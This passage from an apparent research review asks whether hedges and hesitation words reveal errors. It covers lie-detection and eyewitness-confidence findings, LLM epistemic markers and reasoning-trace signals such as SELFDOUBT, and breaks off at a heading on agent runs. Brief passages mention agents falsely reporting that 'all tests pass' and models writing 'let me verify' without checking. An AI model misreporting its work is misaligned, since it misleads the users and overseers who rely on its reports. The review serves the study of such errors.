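Still, people's intuitions were better than their stated beliefs. Eye contact is prominent in surveys of beliefs about lying, but it was only weakly related to people's judgments of who was lying. Across 57 cues, those more strongly related to lying also tended to be more strongly related to judgments, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.72 when Hartwig and Bond compared cues within the same studies. They found no cue that people consistently mistook for a sign of lying when it indicated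 honesty, or the reverse. The main error was one of degree, in that the average cue was almost three times as strongly related to judgments as to actual lying.

To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond turned to studies that used several cues at once. They split the correlation between people's judgments and the truth into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

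0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well a statistical combination of cues predicts who is lying, and the 0.63 measures how well the cues predict whom people will suspect. The 0.93 is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it shows whether people combine the cues in roughly the right way.

Hartwig and Bond blame weak cues more than wrong beliefs for people's poor lie detection. Under the formula, teaching people to weigh the cues perfectly would raise the match to 1 but accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lies that well, accuracy would be 0.47 with no change in the judges.

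The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers, assuming that anything the measured cues miss about lying is unrelated to anything they miss about people's judgments. But listeners might pick up on real signs of lying that researchers did not measure. Using estimates of this effect from other fields, Hartwig and Bond put the match between 0.73 and 0.86. Their conclusion still holds, because even at 0.73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

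### Why cues disappear in the next study

Luke (2019), in *Lessons from Pinocchio*, used data from deception studies and computer simulations to argue that publication bias, small samples and small numbers of studies have inflated many of the published effects. Suppose that liars and truth-tellers truly differ on some cue by a d of 0.1, and that each study compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The difference will be statistically significant only in studies that measure it at about 0.64 or more. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effect will be several times the true one. Luke concluded that the existing literature often cannot show whether a particular cue is real or a false positive.

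Levine found that cues to lying looked weaker in later research, as one would expect if early results were exaggerated. A 1981 meta-analysis put the effect of lying on vocal pitch at a d of 2.26, large enough to make pitch an excellent lie detector. By 2003 the estimate was 0.21. The estimate for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39 over the same period. In general, the more often researchers had studied a cue, the smaller its average effect.

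Yet individual experiments keep finding cues that distinguish lies from truths. The 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond covered 144 statistical attempts to tell them apart, and the average result corresponded to about 68% accuracy. Most of that accuracy came from the single best cue in each study, which had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying. No specific cue has an average correlation close to 0.43 across studies.

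Levine's explanation is that the best cue changes from study to study. Suppose researchers code ten cues in 100 interviews and use a computer to find the combination that best separates the lies from the truths. The resulting formula will fit the peculiarities of those 100 interviews, which statisticians call overfitting. Another team that codes the same ten cues in new interviews will probably also get a good result, but with different cues or with the same cues pointing the other way. Both papers will report success, and the failure would show only if someone used the first team's formula to predict the second team's data, which deception researchers seldom do.

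In 2005, Levine and colleagues tested whether training improves lie detection. They taught one group to look for four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and another group to look for four cues that it had not. The first group did worse than both the second group and people who had received no training. When the researchers examined the recordings, they found that three of the first group's four cues were significantly related to lying, but in the opposite direction from the published findings.

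The recordings featured only two speakers, who each told four truths and four lies. The effects of lying on the cues ranged from 0.20 to 0.35, while the two speakers differed from each other by as much as 2.72, so the cues mostly showed who was speaking. Two speakers are too few to draw conclusions from the reversal about liars in general, but Levine's point is that a cue can be statistically reliable in one set of statements and useless in another.

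Luke argues that many reported cues to lying may be noise from small studies, while Levine thinks cues often do exist, but only for a particular speaker in a particular situation. Either way, a cue deserves trust only after it has worked on statements other than those used to discover it.

### Asking better questions

If weak cues are the main problem, training people to read them is unlikely to help much. Hartwig and Bond recommend interviewing people in ways that make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

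In one experiment, all the volunteers touched a briefcase, and the liars also stole a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found the person's fingerprints on the briefcase, liars and truth-tellers both gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something, and observers could not tell them apart. Other interviewers kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase. Many liars then said they had not been near it, which contradicted the evidence.

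Levine cites a field experiment at international airports in which security agents tried to identify mock passengers planted by the researchers. Agents trained to look for suspicious behavior caught 3% of them, while agents trained to question travelers about the content of their stories caught about two-thirds. In both experiments, the advantage came from what people said in answer to well-chosen questions, so interviewers did not need to know whether a nervous voice or a tentative phrase was a sign of lying.

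### Confidence at a first identification

A witness who picks the wrong person from a lineup is usually trying to tell the truth. A lineup contains one suspect, who may or may not be guilty, and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Researchers stage or film a mock crime so that they know who the culprit is. They show witnesses a lineup, with or without the culprit in it, and ask how confident the witnesses are in their decision.

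*Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy* (Sporer, Penrod and colleagues, 1995) pooled 30 studies of eyewitness lineups. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone and 0.12 among those who said the culprit wasn't there. A likely reason is that a witness who picks someone can judge how well one face matches a memory, while a witness who rejects the whole lineup has no single match to judge.

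Witnesses' confidence can be informative even when it correlates only weakly with accuracy, as Juslin, Olsson and Winman (1996) showed. Many psychologists had taken correlations like 0.41 to mean that confidence was not much use in court. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 90% sure, the other half say they are 60% sure, and both groups are exactly as accurate as they say. Their confidence is perfectly calibrated, and a juror would be right to treat the two groups differently. But the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.35, because confidence varies little among these witnesses and because those who are 60% sure are still often right.

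Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, therefore asked a more practical question: when a witness picks the suspect with high confidence, how often is the suspect guilty? In experiments with good procedures, the answer was typically well over 90%. Identifications made with low confidence were much more error-prone. Wixted and Wells set out five conditions for what they call a pristine procedure:

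- The lineup contains only one suspect, so that a witness who guesses will usually pick a filler and reveal the mistake.
- The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer who runs the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, and so can't give hints.
- The police record the witness's confidence immediately, before anyone comments on the choice.

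They also require that the test be the witness's first, because seeing a suspect's face in one lineup makes it more familiar in the next.

Experiments on feedback show why early recording matters. Wells and Bradfield (1998) had people watch a security video of a gunman and then try to identify him from a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who made a choice was wrong. The researchers told some of them that they had identified the actual suspect. Those people later remembered having been more certain when they chose than those who were not told this. They also remembered having had a better view of the gunman, which might have justified that certainty.

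The same thing seems to happen in real cases. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the trials of 161 people whom eyewitnesses had identified and DNA tests later cleared. Nearly all the witnesses were certain in court, but in 57% of the trials, the record showed that the witness had been unsure at first, or had earlier picked someone else or nobody. These cases show that a witness who is confident at trial may have had earlier doubts that would have been informative. Because Garrett looked only at wrongful convictions, they don't show how often confident witnesses are right in general.

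Even with good procedure, a witness may be sincerely and confidently wrong if an innocent suspect happens to look very much like the culprit, because the suspect will strongly match the witness's memory. The reliability of a confident identification also depends on the base rate, the share of lineups that contain a guilty suspect. If police put people into lineups on a hunch, more of the confident identifications will be mistaken, even if witnesses behave exactly as they do in the experiments.

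Unlike the speakers in deception research, these witnesses state their confidence in one specific decision when asked, so nobody has to infer it from their voice or wording. Most importantly, the strength of a witness's memory influences both the decision and the confidence, so the two should be related. But a liar already knows that the statement is false and chooses how certain to sound in order to be believed.

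### What applies to agents

An agent's false report may be a mistake rather than a lie. A coding agent that misreads a test result may write "all tests pass" in the same words and tone it would use after a real success. Theories of deception often attribute cues to fear of being caught, guilt or the strain of keeping a story straight, but a mistaken agent has no deception to conceal. A written report also has no vocal cues, such as pitch or a tremor. The finding that liars sound slightly less certain therefore gives little reason to expect more hedges in agents' false reports, and the effect was weak and inconsistent even among people.

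Deception research also measures sincerity rather than task outcomes. A speaker's "I don't remember" is a weak sign that the rest of the account is sincere. An agent's "I couldn't run the tests" may likewise suggest that its report is candid, but it also gives the reader a reason to doubt that the code works.

Many false reports of success resemble a mistaken witness's testimony more than a lie. This comparison suggests that an agent's confidence may be more useful when it concerns one specific claim and is recorded before anyone has reacted, like a witness's first identification. A final report written after a user has said "great, that looks right" is more like testimony at trial. A weak check could have the same effect as an unfair lineup. If an agent tests its code with a test that a broken program would also pass, the result may make it confident for a bad reason. This is an analogy,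 not a finding about agents, and it depends on a model having some internal signal that, like the strength of a memory, affects both its answer and its confidence.

Levine's warning about cues applies to agents with less guesswork. Agents built on different models may word their reports very differently, just as the two speakers in the 2005 recordings did. Pooling cautious reports from a capable agent with breezy reports from a weak one can mislead researchers, just as pooling easy and hard tasks can. But researchers can run the same agent on thousands of tasks, which they cannot do with people, so they can check any marker that looks informative on plenty of fresh runs.

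## Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

The validity of a model's hedges depends partly on how well they match its internal confidence. Researchers can study this separately from how well the hedges track the accuracy of its answers.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how a model's wording relates to its internal confidence. The researchers had GPT-4 judge political statements that fact-checkers had already rated, and scored how assertive its explanations sounded. The scores agreed well with people's impressions but were only weakly related to the model's internal certainty. The explanations sounded assertive even when that certainty was low.

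Even with a weak relation of this kind, a model might use "perhaps" consistently but differently from people, for instance whenever its confidence is around 80%. A reader who learned that habit could interpret the word correctly. Two later studies tested whether models have stable habits like this.

### Estimating confidence from repeated answers

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If 20 attempts all name the same film director, the model's confidence in that name is high. If they name nine different people, it is low. Liu and Cohan turn this idea into a number for each sentence:

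1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times.
3. A second model compares the sentence with each new answer. It scores 0 if they are consistent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the comparison doesn't apply.
4. The confidence is 1 minus the average score.

Suppose a model writes "I think the director was Ana Ruiz". Of the 20 new answers, 14 agree, 4 name someone else and 2 don't settle the matter. The scores add up to 5, so the average is 0.25 and the confidence is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

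The second model's comparisons matched human judgments in 98% of the cases that Liu and Cohan checked. But the method measures how stable an answer is, so a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it 20 times and receive a confidence of 1. The method is also much harder to apply to an agent's work than to a one-sentence answer, because someone would have to run the whole task 20 more times, and the runs might solve it in different ways without contradicting each other.

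### What "I think" means to a model

Liu and Cohan define marker internal confidence as the average confidence of the sentences that contain a marker:

marker internal confidence = sum of the confidences of sentences with the marker ÷ number of those sentences

If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55, its value is their average, 0.70. This value is specific to one model and one set of questions. On easier questions, the same model might write "I think" in sentences with confidences of 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, which would raise the value to 0.95.

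To test whether these values are stable, Liu and Cohan calculated them on one batch of questions and used them to predict the confidence of individual sentences in another. In the example, 0.70 differs from the confidence of the four sentences it came from by 0.125 on average, only because their confidence varies. The average difference is 0.25 for the four sentences from the easier questions.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The error averaged 0.12 across the models on new questions from the same dataset and 0.20 on questions from a different one. Every model had a larger error when the dataset changed.

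The values for one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, show what changes:

| Hedge | PopQA (facts about often obscure people and works) | SciQ (science exam questions) | HaluEval (spotting made-up answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The model was more confident when it used "possibly" on science questions (SciQ) than when it used "probably" on obscure facts (PopQA). In a survey that Liu and Cohan cite, the typical person took "likely" to mean about 70%. That is close to the model's confidence on PopQA but far below its confidence on SciQ, where its repeated answers almost never conflicted.

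Different hedges also had similar values within a dataset. On SciQ, "probably" and "possibly" differed by only 0.10, although the gap was wider on HaluEval. Across the 13 models, the standard deviation of a model's marker values within a dataset averaged between 8% and 29% of their mean. The confidence of individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the models' choice of hedge did not separate more confident answers from less confident ones well.

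The mismatch between hedge and confidence can be larger in single answers. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade" when its confidence in that birthplace was 1.00. GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, but its confidence in that sentence was only 0.25. The second case is partly a classification problem, since "often" need not express doubt.

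Larger models in the same family tended to use their markers more consistently across datasets, but their hedges were no easier to tell apart. Liu and Cohan also told four of the models that they had "excellent self-awareness" of their own confidence, which made the markers' values even more alike in all four.

Under the standard instructions in these experiments, the models had to hedge and keep their answers to a few sentences. The results therefore don't show how often the same models would hedge without being asked, as in the trivia answers that Sadi and colleagues studied.

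### Do hedges at least keep their order?

A reader could still use hedges without knowing their exact values if "probably" always went with more confidence than "possibly". Liu and Cohan tested this by ranking each model's markers on one dataset, then on another, and correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

The order looked less stable when Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, which the rankings had included as if "no hedge" were one more marker. The median correlation across the 13 models dropped from 0.77 to 0.39, and the correlation fell for 11 of them. For GPT-5 it went from 0.83 to 0.33, and for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03.

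One item that always ranks first can inflate this kind of correlation. Suppose a model has four hedges, and unhedged sentences always rank above all of them. Even if the four hedges fall in a random order on each dataset, the rank correlation over the five items will average 0.5.

So for most of these models, whether they hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge they use. If an agent writes "this should work" in one report and "this will probably work" in the next, a reader has little reason to trust one more than the other.

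Even the simpler distinction between hedged and unhedged sentences can fail to match the model's confidence. In GPT-5's answers to the science questions, average confidence was 0.74 for unhedged sentences and 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

### The accuracy of answers with each marker

Internal confidence is only a means to an end for most readers, who want to know whether the answer is right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, a separate team from Liu and Cohan, skipped the internal step. They defined a marker's confidence as its accuracy:

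marker confidence = correct answers containing the marker ÷ all answers containing the marker

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are correct, the marker's confidence is 80%. Calculating this requires knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't require repeated sampling.

The team tested seven models on seven datasets, which included math word problems, medical exams and legal questions. They measured how often answers with each marker were correct on one set of questions, then used that rate to predict accuracy on another set. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 8.2 percentage points when both sets came from the same dataset and 17.7 points when they came from different ones. GPT-4o's gap grew only from 8.6 to 11.8 points when the dataset changed, while the gap for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, grew from 10.6 to 24.8.

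For comparison, Liu and colleagues asked the same models to state their confidence as a percentage, which gave an average gap of 16.6 points. The gap for markers was much smaller within a dataset and about the same across datasets. However, this comparison favors the markers because the researchers first measured the markers' accuracy on questions with known answers, but used the percentages as stated.

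Some of the change between tasks is expected because, even if a marker's likelihood ratio stays the same, answers that contain it will be right more often on tasks where the model's overall success rate is higher.

The data partly fit this pattern. The accuracy of answers containing a given marker correlated strongly with the model's overall accuracy on the same dataset (0.76 on average). Liu and Cohan found a similar but usually weaker relation for internal confidence.

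But if every marker kept the same likelihood ratio, a change in the success rate would not change the markers' ranking by accuracy. The rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. The average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only markers that appeared at least 100 times, so small samples are not the main reason for the low correlation, and the models did use the same words differently on different kinds of questions.

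The models also had few phrases that reliably signaled a wrong answer. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a reasonably common marker with an accuracy below 10%. Accuracy that low is hard to reach on yes/no questions, where a random guess is right half the time, but it was easier to reach on several of the other datasets.

The success rate for an agent's phrase applies mainly to the kind of work where someone measured it. If "this should work" preceded success in 85% of an agent's small bug fixes, that figure is of little use for predicting success when the agent writes the same phrase at the end of a database migration.

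### Good order, poor coverage

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a system for answering questions when the supplied information may be wrong. The language model first writes short notes from its own knowledge. A small separate network estimates how reliable each note is and labels it "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The language model then reads the notes and writes an answer that gives both the supplied information and its own knowledge. It is instructed to match the confidence of the notes.

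Pham Van and Tran grouped the claims about the model's own knowledge by the wording it had used:

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: claims | Share right | Llama-3.1-8B: claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

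The first three rows are in the right order for both models, with large gaps between them. A reader who sees "not sure" in Qwen's answer has good reason to check it.

The problem is in the last row, where Qwen left out the confidence wording in two-thirds of its claims, despite the instructions. Those claims were right 58.7% of the time, compared with about 62% for all its claims, so the missing wording gave a reader almost no help in judging whether a claim was right. They also included 73% of Qwen's errors, and only 14% of its errors came with "I believe", "not sure" or similar words.

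Among the Qwen claims with confidence wording, the counts in the table give an AUROC of 0.70. People tend to read plain assertions as confident. If every unmarked claim is counted as being as certain as "I am confident", the AUROC for all the claims is 0.55.

Llama's wording was less accurate where it appeared, with an AUROC of 0.65. But it appeared in 71% of Llama's claims, which made it more informative overall, with an AUROC of 0.61 across all claims.

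For both models, the prompt's template called for the phrase "As far as I know" before every one of these claims. Many word lists would count that phrase as a hedge, but it could not help a reader tell right claims from wrong ones, because the template called for it before both.

These results don't show that language models hedge this well on their own. Pham Van and Tran trained the separate network on notes they could check against known facts, and one of its inputs was how often a note reappeared when the model wrote its notes six times. The network separated true notes from false ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 when Qwen was asked to judge whether each note was correct. The study does show that a model can pass on a well-founded level of confidence in ordinary words, at least when it includes them.

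### Hedging in seven languages

Nearly all of this research is in English. Terranova and colleagues compared several measures of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They gave 23 versions of open-weight models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language and measured confidence in four ways:

- the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter
- how often it chose the same letter in ten attempts
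- the hedge it wrote when asked to describe its confidence in words
- the percentage it gave when asked for a number

To convert the hedges into probabilities, they asked native speakers how confident 560 sample answers sounded, then matched each new hedge to the most similar rated ones. By this method, a hedge is well calibrated only if its ordinary meaning to a human reader matches the model's accuracy, whereas Liu and Cohan let each model's own behavior define what its hedges meant.

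The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, then hedges, then percentages. The hedges were sometimes too confident and sometimes too cautious. Some implied less than a 25% chance of being right, which is lower than the chance from random guessing among four options.

Asking for a hedge also affected the internal measure. The average calibration error of the letter probabilities was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, and 0.28 when it also asked for a hedge and gave examples. A researcher who compares a model's hedges with its internal confidence therefore needs to measure both under the same prompt.

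The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options and had five of the models write free-form answers. The hedges then had a lower calibration error (0.49) than the average probability of the words in the answer (0.54). Word probabilities are a poor measure of confidence in this setting because they also depend on how predictable the phrasing is, so a model can assign a high probability to every word of a fluent but false sentence.

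However, both measures barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.55), and only about a quarter of the answers were right. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. But this small test is more relevant to agents than the multiple-choice results, because agents write free-form reports.

On the multiple-choice questions, calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference could have been due to chance. The models also answered more questions correctly in English, which explains part of the gap. When Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, language still made a difference, which was especially clear for hedges.

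Human readers' ratings also differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than most others to phrases meant to express very low confidence, while Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to phrases meant to express high confidence. Some of the difference may come from the phrases themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote them separately in each language and they were not exact translations. Each language also had only seven to ten raters.

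Japanese readers disagreed most about answers that hedged twice, such as one that meant "I can't assert it, but it may be A". Some read this as almost no confidence, and others as low to moderate confidence.

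## Hesitation words in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. It often contains words such as "wait", "maybe" and "let me check".

Hesitation words in a trace differ from hedges addressed to a user because a trace is working text. In a trace, "maybe x is negative" can introduce an idea that the model drops two lines later. "Wait" often marks a break with the previous step, and "let me check" comes before an action. A trace can therefore contain many of these words and still lead to an answer that deserves full confidence.

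The wording of a trace can also affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examined details that three models included in over 99% of their responses. Inserting hints into the reasoning lowered that share by 73 to 92 percentage points. But a trace is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 697 traces ended in a wrong number, and in 434 of them the number did not follow from the visible reasoning.

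### The hedge-to-verify ratio

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested whether counting words in a trace can predict if the answer is right. Their idea is that doubt matters less if the model acts on it. "Maybe" expresses doubt, while "let me verify" suggests that the model is doing something about it. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect seed words.** The researchers asked four models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are uncertain and 50 that people use when they test an answer. They kept words that appeared in at least three of a model's five lists, and did so for at least three of the four models. After filtering by meaning, they used the top ten of each kind, such as "possibly" and "maybe" for hedging and "check" and "prove" for verification.
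2. **Expand the vocabulary for each model.** From 90 of a model's traces, they extracted phrases of one to three words that appeared in at least nine traces. A program that represents meanings as numbers measured how close each phrase was to the two sets of seeds. Phrases clearly closer to one set joined that model's vocabulary.
3. **Calculate the ratio.** They counted both kinds of phrase in each new trace and divided one count by the other.
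4. **Add the model's stated confidence.** They also asked the model how confident it was, as a percentage, and combined the two signals.

The formula for the third step is:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedging phrases ÷ (verification phrases + 1)

A trace with six hedging phrases and two verification phrases scores 6 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2. With five verification phrases, it would score 1. The added 1 prevents division by zero when a trace contains no verification phrases.

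The final score puts both signals on the same scale by measuring how many standard deviations each is from its average:

SELFDOUBT score = standardized confidence − standardized ratio

If a model's stated confidence is half a standard deviation above average and its ratio is one standard deviation below average, the score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the researchers chose the cut-offs for each model's vocabulary by inspecting its phrases.

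They tested seven models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and ten-option exam questions (MMLU-Pro). Four open-weight models provided full traces. The companies behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash release only summaries of the reasoning, so the researchers used those. The table gives each signal's average AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones:

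| Signal | All models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT score | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Trace length alone | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Semantic volume | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Geometric uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

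Semantic entropy, semantic volume and geometric uncertainty all measure how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question ten times. The hedge-to-verify ratio did at least as well using only a single trace. Sadi and colleagues studied unprompted hedges in answers, which had an AUROC of 0.56. The ratio did much better than that, although the models and questions were different.

The full SELFDOUBT score was only slightly better than trace length combined with stated confidence, and the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out a plain count of hedges, so it doesn't show how much the verification phrases contribute.

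### Traces with no hedges

Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedging phrases, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. These figures imply that the share of traces without hedges was about six times as high among right answers as among wrong ones. For Sadi and colleagues' answers, this ratio was only 1.2.

Pooling the models may exaggerate this result. Claude and Grok produced 29% of all the traces but 60% of those without hedges. If they also answered more questions correctly than the other models, the pooled figure partly reflects which model was answering. Gemini's summaries almost always contained a hedge. Seven had none, and only four of those led to a right answer.

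Pandey and colleagues also checked the 54 hedge-free traces with answers marked wrong. They judged that only eight were clear model mistakes, and blamed the rest on faulty grading or ambiguous questions. That would raise the success rate to 99.4%. But one person did the checking, and only on answers marked wrong. Some answers marked right may also have been wrong, and the same kinds of grading error probably affected traces with hedges.

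The ratio's performance also depends on which words it counts. When the researchers used only the seed words for Claude on MMLU-Pro, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The ratio could also be misleading if a developer trained a model to hedge less, or if a model wrote "let me verify" without checking anything. The researchers did not test either case.

### Comparing right and wrong reasoning

An earlier study, *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025), found that words expressing uncertainty predicted whether an answer was correct better than words expressing confidence did, so wrong answers were easier to predict than right ones. Trace length helped predict correctness on a set of math problems that the models mostly solved, but not on a much harder test where they got about 9% right.

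Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, had reasoning models answer each question 100 times and compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. In the two models whose wording they analyzed, wrong attempts contained more hedges such as "perhaps" and more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", relative to their length.

A different researcher, Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used published traces from open-weight reasoning models. Wang estimated how hedge density differed between right and wrong answers after adjusting for trace length, the model and the question. The hedge list included "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The results differed between two tasks:

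| Task | Extra hedges per 1,000 characters in wrong traces | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| H-ARC (visual grid puzzles) | 0.43 | 0.18 to 0.69 |
| Cortes (reasoning about relations) | 0.82 | −0.82 to 2.45 |

The Cortes result leaves open whether hedging was related to errors there. The estimate was larger than for H-ARC but very uncertain, because each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes. Wrong Cortes traces did contain more repetition than right ones.

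In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label what teachers said in math lessons and briefly explain each label. The labels included restating a student's answer and pressing for reasoning. The models wrote the explanations on request to justify their labels, so these are closer to an answer than to a reasoning trace. The researchers compared 30,300 labels with those of human experts.

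Tentative words such as "might", and words such as "think" and "realize", were more frequent in explanations of wrong labels. Causal words such as "because" were more frequent in explanations of right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12. At either rate, most short explanations would contain no causal words. The frequency of contrast words such as "but" and "however" did not clearly differ.

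Examples from Ahtisham and colleagues raise doubts about their interpretation of tentative words as signs of the model's uncertainty. In one explanation of a wrong label, the model wrote that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", describing the idea the class was discussing. In another, "thinking" referred to the students' thinking. A word count includes these as if they were the model's own doubts or thoughts. The words may still help predict errors, perhaps because certain kinds of classroom talk are harder to label.

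### Choosing the words for each model

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected conversational expressions from each model's traces on competition math problems and ranked them by how well their frequency predicted a right answer. They then sorted the most predictive ones into confident and uncertain groups. For GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, "wait" ranked first, followed by "yes" and "exactly", while "so" had almost no predictive value.

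The researchers divided each trace into stages, for example 50, and measured how densely each group of expressions appeared in each stage. If uncertain expressions outnumbered confident ones in a large enough share of the stages so far, the method predicted failure. On problems they had not used to choose expressions or set thresholds, it was right about 86% of the time. The four models solved between 56% and 77% of the full set of problems, so always predicting success would have been right that often on that set.

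The choice of expressions made a large difference. When the researchers randomly removed half of them, average accuracy in a related test fell from 85% to 67%. The method was also less accurate on graduate-level science questions, at 71% to 88% depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions make it harder to tell the problems a model can solve from those it can't.

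Some of the clearest expressions of uncertainty came near the end of a trace, such as "I think the correct answer is 67, but I'm not entirely sure." Because this sentence concerns the answer the model is about to give, it is much closer to a hedge in an answer than to a "maybe" in the middle of a calculation. Researchers studying whether hesitation during the work is informative should therefore analyze the final lines separately.

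### Why wrong traces contain more hesitation

Hesitation reflects more than the difficulty of the question, since Wang and colleagues found different amounts of it in right and wrong attempts at the same question. Difficulty probably still accounts for much of the signal in the other studies. Zhang and colleagues could predict success with about 98% accuracy from a model's internal state after it read the problem but before it wrote any reasoning. Their word lists also include "difficult" as an uncertain expression and "easy" as a confident one, and both may describe the problem more than the attempt.

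Trace length also explains part of the pattern, since wrong traces are often longer. But the difference remained after adjustment for length in Wang's H-ARC data and in Wang and colleagues' repeated attempts. In the SELFDOUBT experiments, the hedge-to-verify ratio had a higher AUROC than trace length in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and question set.

But the ratio depends on trace length. A trace with two hedging phrases and one verification phrase scores 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1, while a trace ten times as long with the same mix scores 20 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 1.8. A trace with no hedges is also likely to be short.

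Hesitation may also be a style that models pick up during training. If so, hedging should vary widely between models for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Pandey and colleagues found that 53% of Claude's summaries contained no hedges, compared with only 0.9% of Gemini's, though each model had its own vocabulary. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, treat hedging that increases over a trace as one of several signs of error. They give self-directed questions less weight in wordier traces, where such questions may be part of a careful explanation. Style is a good reason not to compare raw hedge counts between models, but it can't easily explain why the same model hesitates more in its wrong attempts at the same question.

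The hardest explanation to test is that hesitation leads to useful checking. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), verification and evaluation took up a slightly smaller share of wrong traces than of right ones, which fits this explanation. This can be true even though "wait" is more common in wrong attempts.

Suppose that 100 attempts contain no mistakes and succeed, while another 100 contain a mistake. In 50 of the attempts with a mistake, the model writes "wait" and rechecks its work, and it fixes the mistake in 25 of them. The other 50 all fail. Attempts with "wait" then succeed 50% of the time, while attempts without it succeed 67% of the time (100 of 150). "Wait" is associated with a lower success rate even though the rechecking saved 25 attempts.

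A trace without hesitation can mean that nothing went wrong or that the model missed a mistake. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined small models on ten problems that larger models handled much better. It classed a step as "overconfident" if the model assigned a probability above roughly 95% to most of the words and symbols it wrote. About 95% of the clearly wrong steps were overconfident, compared with only 38% of all steps. The researchers therefore had a larger model take over after an overconfident step. It also took over when the small model wrote words such as "wait" or "hmm" in several steps in a row, which they took as a sign that the small model was stuck.

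An experiment could separate useful checking from mere hesitation by changing whether the model can hesitate. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that suppressing words such as "wait" and "hmm" made reasoning more efficient without reducing accuracy. This suggests that the words are often unnecessary, but the models may have done the same checking using different words. Wang proposes randomly assigning different limits on reasoning length to repeated attempts at the same question, which would show whether more reasoning helps even if long attempts fail more often.

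### From single questions to agent runs

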